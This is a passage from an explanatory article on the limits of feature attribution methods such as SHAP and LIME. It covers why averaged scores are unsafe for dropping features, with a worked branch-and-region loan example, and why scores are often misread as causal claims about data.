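
They also tested trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets. For each dataset, they trained ten networks and explained 20 test cases. They then moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded how the output changed. One task was to predict from the scores whether increasing the feature would raise the output more than decreasing it. The other was to identify the features to which the output was most sensitive.

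SHAP and IG did about as well as random guessing in almost all the tests. On tabular data, gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better, though not reliably. These three methods had an advantage because the tasks concerned small changes to the input. The researchers also sampled LIME's altered rows close to the input instead of using its default bins, so LIME's results here don't carry over to its default settings.

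### What changes for discrete features

The experiments left out categorical features, and the theorem covers only continuous inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues say the same proof would work for discrete inputs with more than a few distinct values, but would need more notation. A count of missed payments could qualify, since a model can behave one way between two and four payments and another way outside that range.

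If a model uses only one yes/no feature, the sign of that feature's score is always right. The score is (1 − p) times the difference between the output for the applicant's value and the output for the other value, where p is the share of the background data that has the applicant's value. With several yes/no features, the sign can still mislead. In the manual-review model, for example, being a new customer has a positive score, but changing that feature has no effect. An unordered category such as occupation can't be increased, so the user has to say which other category they mean.

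An analyst can check directly whether changing a feature changes the output by making the change and rerunning the model. For a yes/no feature, this takes one extra run. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the same approach for continuous inputs, where it takes many more runs. In their example, a user wants to know whether changing ten features by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. About 20,000 runs would detect such a change over 90% of the time, provided the output can't change faster than the inputs. With ten yes/no features, an analyst can try all 1,024 combinations.

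The altered row should describe a possible person. If an applicant asks what a higher income would do, the analyst has to recalculate the debt-to-income ratio too. The answer applies to the current model, so it may not hold if the lender retrains the model before the applicant reapplies.

### When the average score is low

Analysts often average the absolute scores over a dataset and drop the columns with the lowest averages. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that this is unsafe under marginal replacement, even when the average is exactly zero. In its counterexample, all the data lie on a ring in two dimensions. The model's output clearly depends on both features, but the first feature scores zero at every point on the ring. The researchers used linear programming to choose outputs off the ring that cancel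 the first feature's effects on the ring.

The same can happen with two categorical columns. Suppose a lender has four equally busy branches, with A and B in the north and C and D in the south. A model receives both the branch and the region, and gives these probabilities of approval:

| Branch | Region = north | Region = south |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| C | 0.8 | 0.4 |
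| D | 0.2 | 0.6 |

Only four of the eight combinations can occur. For a customer of branch A, the average output is 0.5 when both columns are absent, 0.6 when only the branch is present, and 0.5 when only the region is present. The branch raises the average by 0.1 if it is added first and lowers it by 0.1 if it is added second, so its score is zero. The same cancellation occurs at the other three branches.

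The region gets a score of −0.1 or +0.1, so an analyst who relied on the averages would drop the branch and keep the region. But the average probability for real customers is 0.5 in each region, and the region alone can't distinguish A from B. Dropping the branch would remove all the useful information. Conditional replacement would avoid this mistake here, because it would give branch A a score of −0.1 and the region a score of zero.

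Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature can be safely dropped if its score is zero for every combination of values that occur separately in the data, including combinations that never occur together. In the example, the branch scores 0.2 for the impossible customer of branch A in the south, which reveals that the model uses it. To include such rows in practice, the researchers change the calculation as follows:

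1. Shuffle each column of the table independently.
2. Run KernelSHAP with the shuffled table, both as background data and as the rows to explain.
3. Average the absolute scores for each feature.

The branch's average rises from 0 to 0.1. Here the impossible rows expose behaviour that can cancel out on the real rows, although creating such rows is usually a flaw in an explanation.

The guarantee is weaker when the average score is small but not zero. Suppose the model's output lies between 0 and 1, there are d features, and a feature's average score over the shuffled distribution is at most ε. Then some function that doesn't use the feature matches the model with a mean squared error below d²ε. With 12 features and an average of 0.001, this limit is 0.144, or a root-mean-square error of up to 0.38. Guaranteeing a root-mean-square error below 0.1 would require an average of about 0.00007. The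 limit applies to the error averaged over the shuffled rows, so the error on real rows could be larger if they make up only a small part of the shuffled distribution. For KernelSHAP, the limit includes an extra term for sampling error.

An average can also hide a feature that strongly affects only a few predictions. For example, a fraud flag that applies to one applicant in a thousand and raises the predicted risk by 0.5 has an average absolute score of only about 0.001, but dropping it would greatly change those applicants' predictions.

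Bhattacharjee and colleagues themselves say there are better ways to choose which features to drop. The most direct is to retrain the model without a column and compare its accuracy on data held back from training, both overall and for groups such as the flagged applicants. Analysts should remove columns one at a time, because when two columns duplicate each other, a retrained model can do without either one but not without both.

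### When a score becomes a claim about the world

A score describes a model, but people often use it to describe the data or the world. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, examined 150 business research papers that used SHAP or LIME. They judged that 42% used the scores to draw conclusions about relationships in the data, and that another 15% were ambiguous. Typical claims were that a factor has a positive effect on an outcome or matters more than another factor.

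To test such claims, Ragodos and colleagues simulated 5,000 loan applications with ten features and a linear approval rule, so they knew each feature's true effect. They trained a neural network that predicted approval with 86% accuracy, then checked whether LIME and SHAP explanations for 100 applicants gave the right signs, ranking and top features. LIME did better than SHAP but still poorly, and SHAP did no better than random scores on signs and rankings.

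Much of SHAP's failure follows from its definition, as in the missed-payments example. If values fall above and below the average equally often, even exact scores for a linear model match the sign of the coefficient only about half the time. One simulated applicant, John, got his largest positive score for having no late payments in two years. That score makes sense as a comparison with the average applicant, who had about 12 late payments, but it doesn't mean that late payments improve anyone's chances.

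John's largest negative score, for being married, is harder to defend. Marriage had a small positive effect in the true rule, so an exact score based on that rule would have been positive for him. Either the network had learned a different relationship or SHAP's estimate was inaccurate.

Dividing SHAP's scores by the distance from the average raised the typical rank correlation with the true effects from near 0 to about 0.6, but made the signs for marriage and for having a cosigner less accurate. More accurate networks gave better results, but even one with an area under the ROC curve of 0.99 didn't reliably produce the right signs. A network can predict well while relying on related columns in different proportions from the true rule.

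Related columns caused further errors. In the simulation, marriage made an applicant more likely to have a cosigner, and several other columns determined the credit score. When Ragodos and colleagues made the cosigner and credit score columns independent of the others, both methods ranked the features more accurately. Part of the earlier error may come from a difference in definitions, because the researchers counted marriage's effect through the cosigner as part of marriage's true effect, while SHAP with marginal replacement credits it to the cosigner column.

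Even a model that correctly learned every relationship in the data wouldn't show what causes what. Suppose lenders ask for a cosigner mainly when an applicant seems risky. A model may then correctly learn that people with cosigners default more often, and the cosigner feature may get a high positive score toward predicted default. But banning cosigners wouldn't reduce defaults, and might increase them.

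Ragodos and colleagues recommend using scores only to suggest hypotheses, which researchers then test by other means. A researcher could test whether cosigners are associated with default among otherwise similar borrowers by fitting a regression planned for that purpose and reporting its uncertainty. A lender could learn whether requiring a cosigner reduces defaults by randomly assigning the requirement among borderline applicants. If an experiment isn't possible, the researcher needs a causal analysis that accounts for why some applicants had cosigners.
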